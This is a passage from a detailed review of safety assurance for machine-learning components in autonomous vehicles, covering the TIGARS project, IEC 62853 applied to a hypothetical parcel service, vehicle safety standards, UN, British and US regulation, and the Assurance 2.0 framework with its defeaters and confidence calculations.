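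They compared the combination with ordinary STPA on a railway level crossing. The combination found hazards that STPA had missed, such as an alarm so slow that it sounds only after the train arrives, but it missed others involving particular components, such as a command that disables the wrong sensor. They then added "too much" and "too little" to the questions and applied the method to a car changing lanes. This revealed that the car might judge a gap to be wider than it is, a plausible error for a learned component.

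Toda and colleagues therefore recommend their method for the early concept stage and other methods once designers have chosen the components. The parcel service was at that early stage, so it would need a further analysis of its actual cameras, networks and computers before launch.

### Turning the standard into requirements

Matsubara and Bloomfield used only the failure response view. They took each outcome the standard requires, rewrote it as a requirement for the parcel service, and checked whether the specifications met it. If they did not, Matsubara and Bloomfield could revise the requirement or the specifications and check again, or justify leaving the goal unmet for now.

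One outcome is that the organisation mitigates the immediate harm of failures. For the parcel service, this became a requirement for recovery procedures, such as resuming the delivery and compensating users. The eight initial specifications included restarting the vehicle and sending a replacement, but not compensation. They also relied on the vehicle to report its own failure, which would not work if its communications had failed.

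The researchers added more than 20 specifications by repeating these checks. This is reasonable evidence that the method finds omissions in a rough first draft, but weaker evidence that the standard was responsible, because they did not compare the result with what the same people might have found in an ordinary review.

Many of the requirements also stayed very close to the standard's wording. Under the method, the provider should specify details such as acceptable downtime, but the published requirements contain no figures, so "as much as possible" could mean a replacement vehicle within half an hour or the next morning.

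### Colours for what the specifications achieved

The researchers recorded their results in Goal Structuring Notation, using argument templates from the standard. They coloured each goal according to how well the specifications met it. The examples below are based on the shortfalls the researchers list, and they list none for the goal in the first row.

| Colour | Meaning | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
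| Green | The specifications fully meet the goal | Users, developers and maintainers receive an account of the failure response |
| Orange | They partly meet it | The provider identifies the key functions it must protect |
| Yellow | They could meet it only if developers also follow other safety standards | The provider agrees how to treat each identified fault |
| Red | They do not meet it, and it needs further development or evaluation during operation | Users continue to trust the service |

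The orange goal is more serious than its colour suggests because the standard's approach begins with the key functions. If the provider overlooks one, it will probably have no plan for losing that function.

Some goals are red because they cannot be met before launch, such as showing that users will continue to trust the service. Others are red because the provider has not done something it could do now, such as writing a recovery procedure. The method allows a service to proceed with unmet goals if there is an appropriate justification, so someone deciding whether to launch needs to know which kind of red each goal is. A plan to evaluate a goal in operation is a good justification only if the goal cannot be met before launch.

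### Three claims about future behaviour

The CAE outline's three claims about the future are easier to judge with an example. Suppose the parcel company has 200 vehicles, and a town on their routes introduces a new kind of temporary road barrier.

1. **People detect the need for change and are accountable for dealing with it.** The company learns about the barriers before a vehicle hits one, and a named manager has to act.
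2. **The agreed change is adequate.** The company retrains the network, and tests show that it detects the barriers without losing its ability to detect other things.
3. **People carry out the change.** Records show that all 200 vehicles run the new version, including the three that were in a garage on the day of the update.

Matsubara's *SEAMS ＆ TIGARS プロジェクト* (2019) presented a draft argument with more detail on the first claim. Companies would collect incident reports, obtain plans for roadworks, and follow discussions of new regulations. The draft also covers changes in users' habits, the growing number of automated vehicles in traffic, and rumours about the service. Regulators have since made some monitoring of vehicles in use mandatory.

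The parcel study contributes mainly to the first claim, because failure response covers noticing and handling failures. The second and third claims depend much more on the change accommodation view, which the researchers left for future work. The first claim also requires a side claim that monitoring will reveal a problem before it does serious harm, which is plausible for a barrier that vehicles meet every day but much less so for a very rare fault.

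#### Attacks on the process of change

Before TIGARS, *Assurance of open systems dependability* (Bloomfield, Butler and Netkachova, 2017) examined the life cycle model behind the standard from a security point of view. In the TIGARS outline, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the process must respond to deliberate attacks as well as accidental changes, and that it must itself withstand attack.

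For example, an attacker could send the parcel company hundreds of false reports of vehicles braking for no reason. If the engineers then made the vehicles less ready to brake, all three claims might appear to hold, since the company would have detected a need, agreed a change and installed it everywhere. The case therefore needs a side claim that the reports are genuine. The company must also be able to change its procedures as threats develop, so the same three claims apply to the procedures.

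A detailed public account of a failure helps people hold the company responsible, but it may also show an attacker how to cause the failure again. Takeyama and Kinoshita suggest that the accountability view should balance transparency against security, privacy and intellectual property.

### Limits of the study and later use of the standard

The parcel service was hypothetical, so the plans were never tested against real customers, breakdowns or software updates. The hazard analysis was a preliminary brainstorm. Matsubara and Bloomfield treat machine learning as one way of implementing a vehicle's functions, so the study also has little to do with learning itself. They recommend that providers monitor, retrain and update learned components throughout the life of the service, but do not work out how.

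The tools for managing the life cycle were even less developed. Takeyama and Kinoshita had a mathematical model of a workflow engine, in which each item would carry evidence that it met the conditions for its current stage. An update without the required test results could not be sent to the vehicles. The engine would check that the evidence and approvals were present, but people would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough. The other two tools, a framework for the necessary evidence and a common platform for using it, were only planned.

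The standard's developers hoped that it would suit systems based on deep learning, for which complete specifications are unrealistic. Japan adopted it as a national standard in September 2020, according to JSA's *ディペンダビリティ マネジメント* (2020). A committee draft, IEC's *Dependability and Emerging Technologies* (2020), relates the standard's process views to international principles for trustworthy AI, for instance by linking accountability achievement to explainability. The draft compares concepts but does not apply the standard to a learning system.

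Other work has addressed parts of the same problem. Adelard's 2021 templates for the defence laboratory Dstl, by Bloomfield and colleagues, include one for adaptation and future changes. In Japan, *Introduction of the “Safety Design and Evaluation Guidebook” for social implementation* (Hiraoka, Akatsu and Tanigawa, 2024) describes guidance on driverless services for both operators and vehicle makers. A draft international standard on systems resilience, ISO/IEC (2024), also covers services. Apart from the TIGARS work, there appears to be no published application of IEC 62853 to a system that uses machine learning.

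## Standards and regulators, then and now

Makoto Takeyama, Shuji Kinoshita and Yoshiki Kinoshita of Kanagawa University reviewed several dozen standards and guidelines, including IEC 62853, for the last TIGARS topic note, in the collection by Bloomfield and colleagues. They called the review a snapshot because many committees had started work only in the previous year or two. Standards bodies have since published most of what was missing, and in June 2026 the UN adopted rules that require a safety case for self-driving vehicles. None of these documents specifies how much evidence is enough for a component like the golf cart's YOLO network.

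### What standards covered in early 2020

The parcel study mentioned two car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. ISO/PAS 21448 matters more for learned components, because a network that fails to recognise someone in a hospital gown isn't good enough even though it hasn't malfunctioned. Bloomfield and colleagues noted, however, that ISO/PAS 21448 applied only up to level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation.

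At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. At level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions but may ask the person to take over. At level 4, it doesn't need a person to take over within its limits. A driverless taxi on a private estate would be at level 4. Work on a full standard for level 3 and above had just begun.

UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous products, was still a draft out for ballot. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI was set up in October 2017 and had published little except standards on big data. Its main projects concerned governance, risk management and data analytics. Another committee was drafting a report on how to test AI-based systems.

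Researchers had suggested ways to write at least some requirements for learned components. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner proposed treating the training data as the requirements for the learned parts and adding conventional requirements, with a monitor to restrict the network's output. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki proposed partial specifications, such as plausible limits on a pedestrian's height. Such a limit could reject a "pedestrian" six metres tall but could not reveal a real pedestrian that the network had missed.

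### Why a standard cannot justify a learned component

Adelard's researchers thought that standards could not justify a learned component, but expected them to help indirectly by spreading good practice. For example, a standard might require the developers of a pedestrian detector to record where every training picture came from. A reviewer could use the record to look for tampering or for conditions missing from the data, but it would not show that the network detects pedestrians.

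Most of the vehicle-level standards and frameworks the TIGARS team considered, including ISO 26262 and UL 4600, already required some form of safety case or justification. The developer must therefore produce an argument about pedestrians and supply the supporting evidence, which is where the team had found gaps.

### What the project asked for

The Kanagawa group made three recommendations about standards:

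1. **Reduce duplication.** Three international committees had published or planned standards on risk management. Even "assurance" had two meanings, since the University of York used it for justified confidence and an ISO standard used it for the grounds for that confidence.
2. **Write an authoritative introduction for newcomers.** Many IT companies were entering the market without a traditional manufacturer's experience, and might concentrate on what they already did well.
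3. **Put the hard problems first.** These included testing learned systems, dealing with human factors, handling systems that adapt, and managing training data. The group thought these more urgent than standards that merely restated general rules for AI.

The third recommendation is the most important for machine learning, but it is missing from the list of recommendations on standards in the project's overview.

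The overview also recommends that regulators and policymakers promote the open systems approach of IEC 62853. It says they should enable manufacturers and operators to share information, including about assurance, and give them incentives to take part in open evaluation. The team expected this to make the public more confident about how vehicles would behave after later changes.

### Standards published since the review

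| Document | Date | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | 2020, third edition 2023 | Detailed prompts for what a safety case for an autonomous product should consider |
| AMLAS | 2021 | A method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Extends the treatment of performance limits to all levels of driving automation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Adapts the car industry's safety standards to AI components, including their training data |
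| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | An overview of how to design and validate vehicles at levels 3 and 4 |

UL 4600 requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, although the assessor may work for the same company. Its long lists of prompts can help engineers find claims they have missed, such as one about the cart meeting a horse. The standard sets no minimum for a vehicle's performance on the road.

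Under ISO 21448, developers should search for hazardous situations they do not yet know about and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which they must set and justify themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest response to the third TIGARS recommendation. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the datasets used to train and test them, and measures to take once the vehicle is in use. It also calls for an assurance argument for the AI system.

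AMLAS is short for *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published through the programme that had part-funded TIGARS. It takes developers through six stages, from defining the learned component's role to deploying it, and gives a safety argument pattern for each.

Suppose the cart's developers used AMLAS for the claim that the object-detection software reports every pedestrian within 20 metres of the cart's path. They might first turn this into a requirement that the network detects at least 99.9% of such pedestrians in daylight. Using the earlier formula for miles without a death, they would need a manageable test of about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss to show this with 95% confidence.

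The developers would find it much harder to show that their pictures represent the estate. Ten kinds each of clothing, posture, lighting, background and distance make 100,000 combinations, so even 50,000 pictures would leave out at least half. The developers would also have to justify choosing those five features and the figure of 99.9%. AMLAS shows where these justifications belong in the argument, so a reviewer can see whether any are missing. But the developers must still supply them, and no procedure can guarantee that they have thought of every relevant feature.

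The other two recommendations have had mixed results. The AI committee published its own risk management standard in 2023, creating the overlap the Kanagawa group had predicted. But it builds on the general standard, which limits the scope for contradiction. ISO/TS 5083 is probably the nearest thing to the introduction the group wanted. It grew out of *Safety First for Automated Driving*, an eleven-company guide included in the TIGARS review. But newcomers will still need to read several of the other documents as well.

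### Three systems of regulation

Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, but they have to obey the law. The UN, British and American federal systems differ most in who must be convinced that a vehicle is safe.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Great Britain | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law demand a safety case? | Yes | Yes, once the UN regulation applies | No |
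| Who judges safety before deployment? | The authority that grants approval | An approval authority, then the transport secretary | The manufacturer |
| Is there a numerical standard for self-driving? | No | No | No federal rule for such systems yet |

#### The UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two closely related texts. One, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, became Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement whose members include the United States.

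Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the draft technical regulation. The manufacturer must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system with regular audits, monitor the vehicles in use, and report safety problems. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

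Several of these duties match what the TIGARS team had asked for. The manufacturer must define where and in what conditions the vehicle will operate, which the cart's developers had not settled. It must also show that its simulations are credible. Amendments proposed that June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Under that requirement, the cart's developers would have had to record that the simulated LiDAR covered only 15 degrees either side of straight ahead.

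The performance requirements are much less specific. For example, an automated driving system (ADS) must detect and respond to relevant objects, and "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements and does not prescribe any technology. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick also calls the approach technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

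This neutrality keeps the rules from going out of date whenever developers adopt a new kind of network. But it also leaves manufacturers with no required detection rate to aim for when they argue that their systems detect pedestrians. Individual countries can add more detail. China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more specific provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

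The people developing the UN rules know that work on evidence is unfinished. An outline of the next phase from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes testing a safety case's suitability and generating evidence among the items that need further consideration. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) likewise treats the rules as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

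#### Great Britain's statement of safety principles

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a stage after approval of the vehicle type. The Secretary of State for Transport must decide whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. For example, vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards, and interact safely with the road users most at risk.

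The draft requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The department considers this a higher standard than average driving, since the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk.

It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, for three reasons. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, local collision records are not always reliable, and results from the road would arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons, and the first is a version of RAND's argument about test mileage. But engineers still have no figure from which to calculate how often a network may miss a pedestrian.

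The department relies on behaviour instead. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. In CAE terms, this argument needs a side claim that vehicles will behave on the road as they did in the assessment.

That assumption is usually safe for people. A learner who stops for 20 different pedestrians almost certainly knows what a pedestrian is. A network may have learned something narrower, such as the outline of an upright adult. If a vehicle stops for all 100 pedestrians in its tests, testers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about three in 100 similar pedestrians. The department expects evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, so an assessment need not depend on so few encounters, but more encounters help only if they include the kinds of people the network tends to miss.

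The Department for Transport asked for views before writing the draft and summarised the 80 responses in a companion document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most respondents who said what information developers should provide before deployment wanted a safety case and test results. Some respondents objected that the plans relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared the plans unfavourably with how the state licenses drivers and regulates medicines.

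The British system is not yet complete. Consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) reports that a minister expected the full framework by late 2027. The department still has to consult on the details of authorisation, so it is too early to say exactly what evidence a developer will have to submit.

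#### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards and can investigate defects once vehicles are on the road. The law requires its standards to be specific and objective, such as a maximum stopping distance that can be measured. A safety case does not easily meet that requirement, because someone has to judge whether its argument is convincing.

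In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA invited comments on the UN draft, including the requirement for a safety case. The UN vote does not change American law, and Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into its own regulations. The draft could still influence what American regulators and companies regard as good evidence.

Federal work has concentrated on adapting existing rules to new designs and removing obsolete ones. NHTSA examined how 81 safety standards could apply to automated vehicles. In January 2026 it also asked which standards had become "vestigial", according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

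Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported the idea of a safety case in its comments to NHTSA, but warned that without independent evaluation the case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also wanted companies to report the distance driven along with any crashes. Crash counts are of little use without the distance, because ten crashes in a million miles is 100 times the rate of ten in 100 million.

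In the organisation's survey of 2,130 American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would provide something close to the evidence that the cart's safety case lacked. An eyesight test for people only has to check how clearly they see, because the examiner can assume that they recognise a child or a wheelchair, but a test for a network would also have to check recognition. Its designers would therefore face the same problem of choosing representative pedestrians.

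### Can regulators judge the cases?

Reviewing a safety case for a learned component takes people who understand both safety arguments and machine learning, and regulators have to recruit them from the same pool as companies do.

The UN regulation includes provisions on the competence of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these also covered countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere, the UK's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting approval. Countries under that agreement generally recognise one another's approvals, so a poor review in one country could affect road safety in others.

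Reviewers also lack agreed guidance on how to interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a second summary, describes draft guidance that explains the requirements for safety cases, simulation and monitoring without adding new obligations. The drafters planned to present a revised version in November 2026, which could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The Department for Transport expected the regulation itself to take effect in early 2027, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to begin their reviews with only a draft to guide them.

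In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes. This work helps them prepare to judge how a vehicle drives, but deciding whether a set of training pictures is complete takes different skills.

Regulators in other industries have described similar difficulties. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop about autonomous inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The challenges raised included off-the-shelf components that may not meet safety standards, traditional validation methods that may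 not suit autonomous systems, and doubts about whether suitable benchmarks and standards were available. All three had appeared in the TIGARS work more than four years earlier.

The participants were clearer about what evidence they expected. They wanted a systematic hazard analysis, tests in both simulated and real settings, and proof that people could intervene. They also wanted tests showing that the AI was independent of the safety system, which would rule out a monitor that relied on the network it was meant to check. The views are anonymous in the report, so readers cannot tell which body held which view.

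The nuclear regulator has long experience of judging safety cases, and Adelard helped to write two reports on AI in the nuclear industry. This suggests some preparation, but it doesn't show how well the regulator could assess a particular network. The workshop and the British driving framework also don't show how many qualified reviewers the authorities have, or how many cases they could handle in a year. The evidence suggests that regulators know what the difficulties are, but their capacity to deal with them is largely unmeasured.

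### What is settled on paper and what is not

Documents now address most of the gaps in standards that the Kanagawa group listed. Standards on performance limits cover driverless vehicles, UL 4600 is in its third edition, and developers have specific guidance on training data and learned components. In countries that apply the UN regulation, the safety case, previously a recommended practice, is now a legal requirement, as is monitoring vehicles after deployment. This monitoring serves some of the aims for which TIGARS promoted IEC 62853, although the regulation does not require that standard.

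Developers still have no accepted way to show that a set of images represents everyone a vehicle will meet, and neither the UN rules nor the British draft sets an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians. There also appears to be no agreed rule for how much evidence developers must renew after retraining a network.

An authority could now reject a safety case for the cart for lacking an argument about the training data. If the developers added one and showed that the network had detected 2,997 of 3,000 test pedestrians, the authority would have to decide for itself whether three misses were too many and whether those were the right pedestrians to test the network on.

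## Assurance 2.0, the revised framework

Bloomfield and colleagues had found that the hardest problems lay in reasoning and evidence, such as extrapolating from simulation or trials to real use, or showing that nobody has compromised the training data. A better diagram of the developers' argument would not help an authority decide, for example, whether three missed pedestrians in 3,000 are too many. The researchers thought structured argument had changed little since the 1990s because its methods often concentrated on structure.

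The project used the working name "Assurance2" for a revised method, in which Adelard had already trained 50 engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out the full version in *Assurance 2.0*, which they called a manifesto. John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. He and Bloomfield had seen ordinary assurance cases "floundering" when engineers applied them to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They also wanted to answer the complaint that assurance slows innovation.

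They responded by making the reasoning stricter. They argue that engineers who know exactly what each step requires spend less time choosing between possible arguments and collecting evidence "just in case".

### Deductive steps

In a deductive step, the upper claim must be true if the claims below it are true. In an inductive step, the lower claims only make the upper one likely. "The cart deals safely with pedestrians, hedges and parked cars, so it deals safely with obstacles" is inductive, because the cart may also meet an obstacle not on the list, such as a horse.

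Bloomfield and Rushby want argument steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Engineers can usually make a step deductive by adding a side claim. Here, the side claim would be that the cart will meet no other kinds of obstacle and that dealing with each kind separately is enough. Writing this down helps engineers notice, before the cart runs on the estate, that both parts are doubtful, since a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked car.

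Early in a project, engineers may not know what the side claim should be. The manifesto allows them to insert a placeholder, "something missing here", with no supporting evidence. This makes the step formally deductive, and the unsupported placeholder serves as a reminder that the argument is incomplete.

The same strictness applies to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a reliability claim based on the evidence "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored. Engineers therefore need the more precise claim that the system met N successive demands without a failure, and that no other failures occurred. They also need a separate step, with its own side claim, to infer reliability from that fact.

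In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call these two kinds of claim "something measured" and "something useful". They illustrate the difference with American aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to suggest adding armour to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the engines needed it, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back and so were missing from the measurements. A log of the pedestrians that the golf cart detected would have the same defect, because it would leave out everyone the cart missed.

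### When remaining doubts are acceptable

No assurance case can remove all doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use indefeasibility, a criterion from the philosophy of knowledge. By this criterion, people are justified in believing a claim when they have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

Engineers may leave some doubts unresolved, provided they have examined them and deliberately accepted them. In 2024, the two authors added that the risk from these residual doubts must be small, both individually and in total. For instance, ten minor warnings that a code analyser cannot settle might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

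The criterion works best for doubts that people can name. If the cart's camera performs badly in fog, the operator can keep the cart indoors on foggy days. But if the network fails to detect people with yellow umbrellas and nobody has thought of that case, nobody will raise it as a doubt to resolve.

It is also hard to know when to stop looking. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists this among the barriers to assessing confidence, since analysts may question whether they can trust their own assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby say indefeasibility provides the stopping condition, but someone still has to judge when the search has been thorough enough. That is much harder for a trained network than for a braking program whose code engineers can read.

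The 2024 paper's account of confidence implies the same limit. The paper, which deals mainly with traditional computer-based systems, says that justified confidence requires a "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, but nobody has that understanding of a network such as YOLO.

### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

A defeater turns a vague worry into a specific doubt that engineers can investigate. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not adequately support the claim, although the claim may still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

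Suppose the cart's developers claim that its LiDAR reliably covers the camera's blind spot, and cite successful simulator tests as evidence.

- **Undercutting:** the simulated LiDAR covered only 15 degrees either side of straight ahead, so the tests show little about objects beside the cart.
- **Rebutting:** in the laboratory, the real LiDAR missed an obstacle in the blind spot or badly misjudged its distance.

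The developers could answer the undercutting defeater with better tests. The rebutting defeater requires them to change the cart or give up the claim.

Some engineers use three categories instead of two. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a method called eliminative argumentation, which separates doubts about the evidence ("undermining") from doubts about the inference drawn from it ("undercutting"). The manifesto uses "undercutting" for both.

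Engineers draw each defeater on the diagram, linked to the part of the case it challenges, and give it its own argument. If the defeater holds, the affected claim normally becomes "unsupported" rather than "false", because a flaw in the argument for a claim does not prove the claim false. If the engineers refute the defeater, they can leave it in the case as a record so that a reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

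Under a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, Adelard, SRI, Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas developed Clarissa, a set of software tools that can help with some of this. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe how engineers label each statement in a case with an object, a property and an environment. The tool translates these labels into logical rules and checks whether the statements fit together, but people must still judge whether the statements are true. The check could in principle flag a claim about the cart on the estate that rests only on evidence about the cart in a simulator.

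### How much a test result is worth

Evidence can fit a claim perfectly and still be nearly worthless, if it would have looked the same had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which compare the two possibilities. One they discuss is a formula that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952:

weight of evidence = [P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|not c)]

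Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e|not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The score lies between −1 and 1. A score near zero means the evidence hardly distinguishes between the two possibilities, and a negative score means the evidence counts against the claim.

Let c be "the cart is safe" and e be "the cart passed its simulator tests". The probabilities below are invented.

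| | Probability that a safe cart passes | Probability that an unsafe cart passes | Score for passing | Score for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undemanding tests | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.60 |
| Demanding tests | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.81 | −0.89 |

The first score is (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.09, so passing the undemanding tests is very weak evidence of safety, although failing them is fairly strong evidence of danger. The tests are still worth running, but mainly to find faults.

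The final probability that the cart is safe can obscure how little the undemanding tests added. An engineer who was 90% sure before the tests should be about 91% sure afterwards, so nearly all of the confidence was there before they began.

The chance that an unsafe cart passes is difficult to estimate because it depends on how the cart is unsafe. Suppose three quarters of the plausible dangerous faults involve behaviour that the simulator leaves out, and carts with those faults pass 95% of the time. If carts with the remaining faults pass 35% of the time, the overall chance that an unsafe cart passes is 80%.

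In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby show why a different kind of evidence is usually more valuable than more of the same. A second piece of evidence adds most when we would not expect it from the first piece alone, but would expect it if the claim were true. After many successful simulator runs, we already expect another success, so success on a test track with real sensors and obstacles would be more informative.

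The authors mostly advise against putting numbers into these formulas. They prefer engineers to ask the questions behind the formulas and answer "low", "medium" or "high". Their example is a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test result is correct. Its developers had checked it thoroughly against the previous version of a system. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the requirements have changed since, because the old check shows nothing about new requirements. Engineers should ask much the same question about a retrained network.

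### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. The manifesto cites a 2011 article by Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, for the criticism that assurance cases are especially vulnerable to this bias. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the concern is natural, since the developers are building a case in the system's favour. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually arrive late and only occasionally.

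Several parts of Assurance 2.0 are meant to counter the bias described earlier. Confirmation measures force engineers to imagine that the claim is false. Engineers also get credit for finding problems when they search for defeaters, much as they do in hazard analysis. The manifesto also suggests a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

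A later addition to the method makes this reversal part of the main argument. Engineers can use eliminative argumentation, in which they start with the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason for believing it. The 2024 paper cites the use of this approach for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

These measures make it harder to ignore contrary evidence, but engineers can still apply them superficially. A team could list 50 trivial defeaters, refute them all and present a case that looks thoroughly tested. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that engineers record each defeater's potential impact and why they included or dismissed it. A reviewer can then check whether the team avoided the difficult questions. For the cart, a list with no defeaters about the training pictures would be a bad sign.

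Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment showing that teams who use their method are less biased. They wrote in 2020 that they would evaluate countercases as people began to use them, and in 2024 that the practical handling of defeaters needed further evaluation.

### Does the doubt just move into the side claims?

Making an argument deductive does not make its conclusion more certain. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the cart passed its simulator tests properly, but only 60% sure that the simulator reproduces everything that matters about the real cart. They could argue inductively that the test results "strongly suggest" safe braking, or they could make the step deductive by adding a side claim that the simulator is good enough. Either way, they should be about 59% confident that the cart brakes safely, if the two judgements are independent and nothing else supports the claim.

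Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a side claim is logically just another subclaim, and have written so since 2020. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they say that the conditions recorded in side claims are "often the main source of residual doubt". They consider this a reason to write the conditions down separately, so that reviewers examine them.

This is a good reply, as the TIGARS experiments illustrate. An engineer who reads "the tests strongly suggest that the cart brakes safely" may not think to question the simulator, but probably will if they have to sign a statement that it reproduces every relevant feature of the cart. The cart's laboratory tests refuted such a statement.

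The reply is less satisfying when nobody knows how to support the side claim. For the pedestrian detector, the side claim might be "the test pictures represent everyone the cart will meet". Stating this claim explicitly shows where the assurance gap is but does not close it.

Under the strict rules, an argument with an unsupported side claim is not sound, so the developers cannot proceed on good test results alone. They must find evidence, restrict where the cart runs, make the case depend more on a monitor, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Under a looser method, they might not have noticed that they had to make this decision.

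### Attempts to calculate confidence

Some researchers have tried to calculate a single figure for confidence in a whole case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such methods by altering the inventors' examples, and found that every method could produce implausible results. In one example, the safety of a system depended on a complete list of its hazards. When confidence in the list fell from 85% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

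Bloomfield and Rushby blame such results on using one calculation to judge both logical soundness and confidence. They have people first decide whether the argument is logically sound, and assess numerical confidence only if it is. A hazard list that almost nobody believes in would fail at the first stage. The 2025 calculation also multiplies by confidence in the side claim, so the 0.01% would reduce the final figure to almost zero.

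Their own earlier methods for calculating confidence had a different weakness. One multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other added up the doubts. If a case rests on 50 pieces of evidence, with 99% confidence in each, the first method gives 61% confidence overall and the second gives 50%. Deleting some of the evidence would increase both figures. They have since stopped recommending these methods for general use.

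The 2025 version chooses a formula according to how the lower claims support the upper one. The report gives an example with three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the three claims support the one above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each removes doubts about the whole claim, independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
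| All three must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All three must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | 55% |

The choice of formula therefore matters much more here than small changes in the individual estimates. The most favourable formula requires independence, which is often hard to justify.

In another of the report's examples, engineers are 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from static analysis, that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the engineers are only 90% confident in the side claim that the methods are independent, the figure falls to just under 90%, which is lower than for testing alone. More evidence should not make a claim less credible, so an engineer who got this result would do better to use the report's conservative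 formula, which takes the higher of the two figures.

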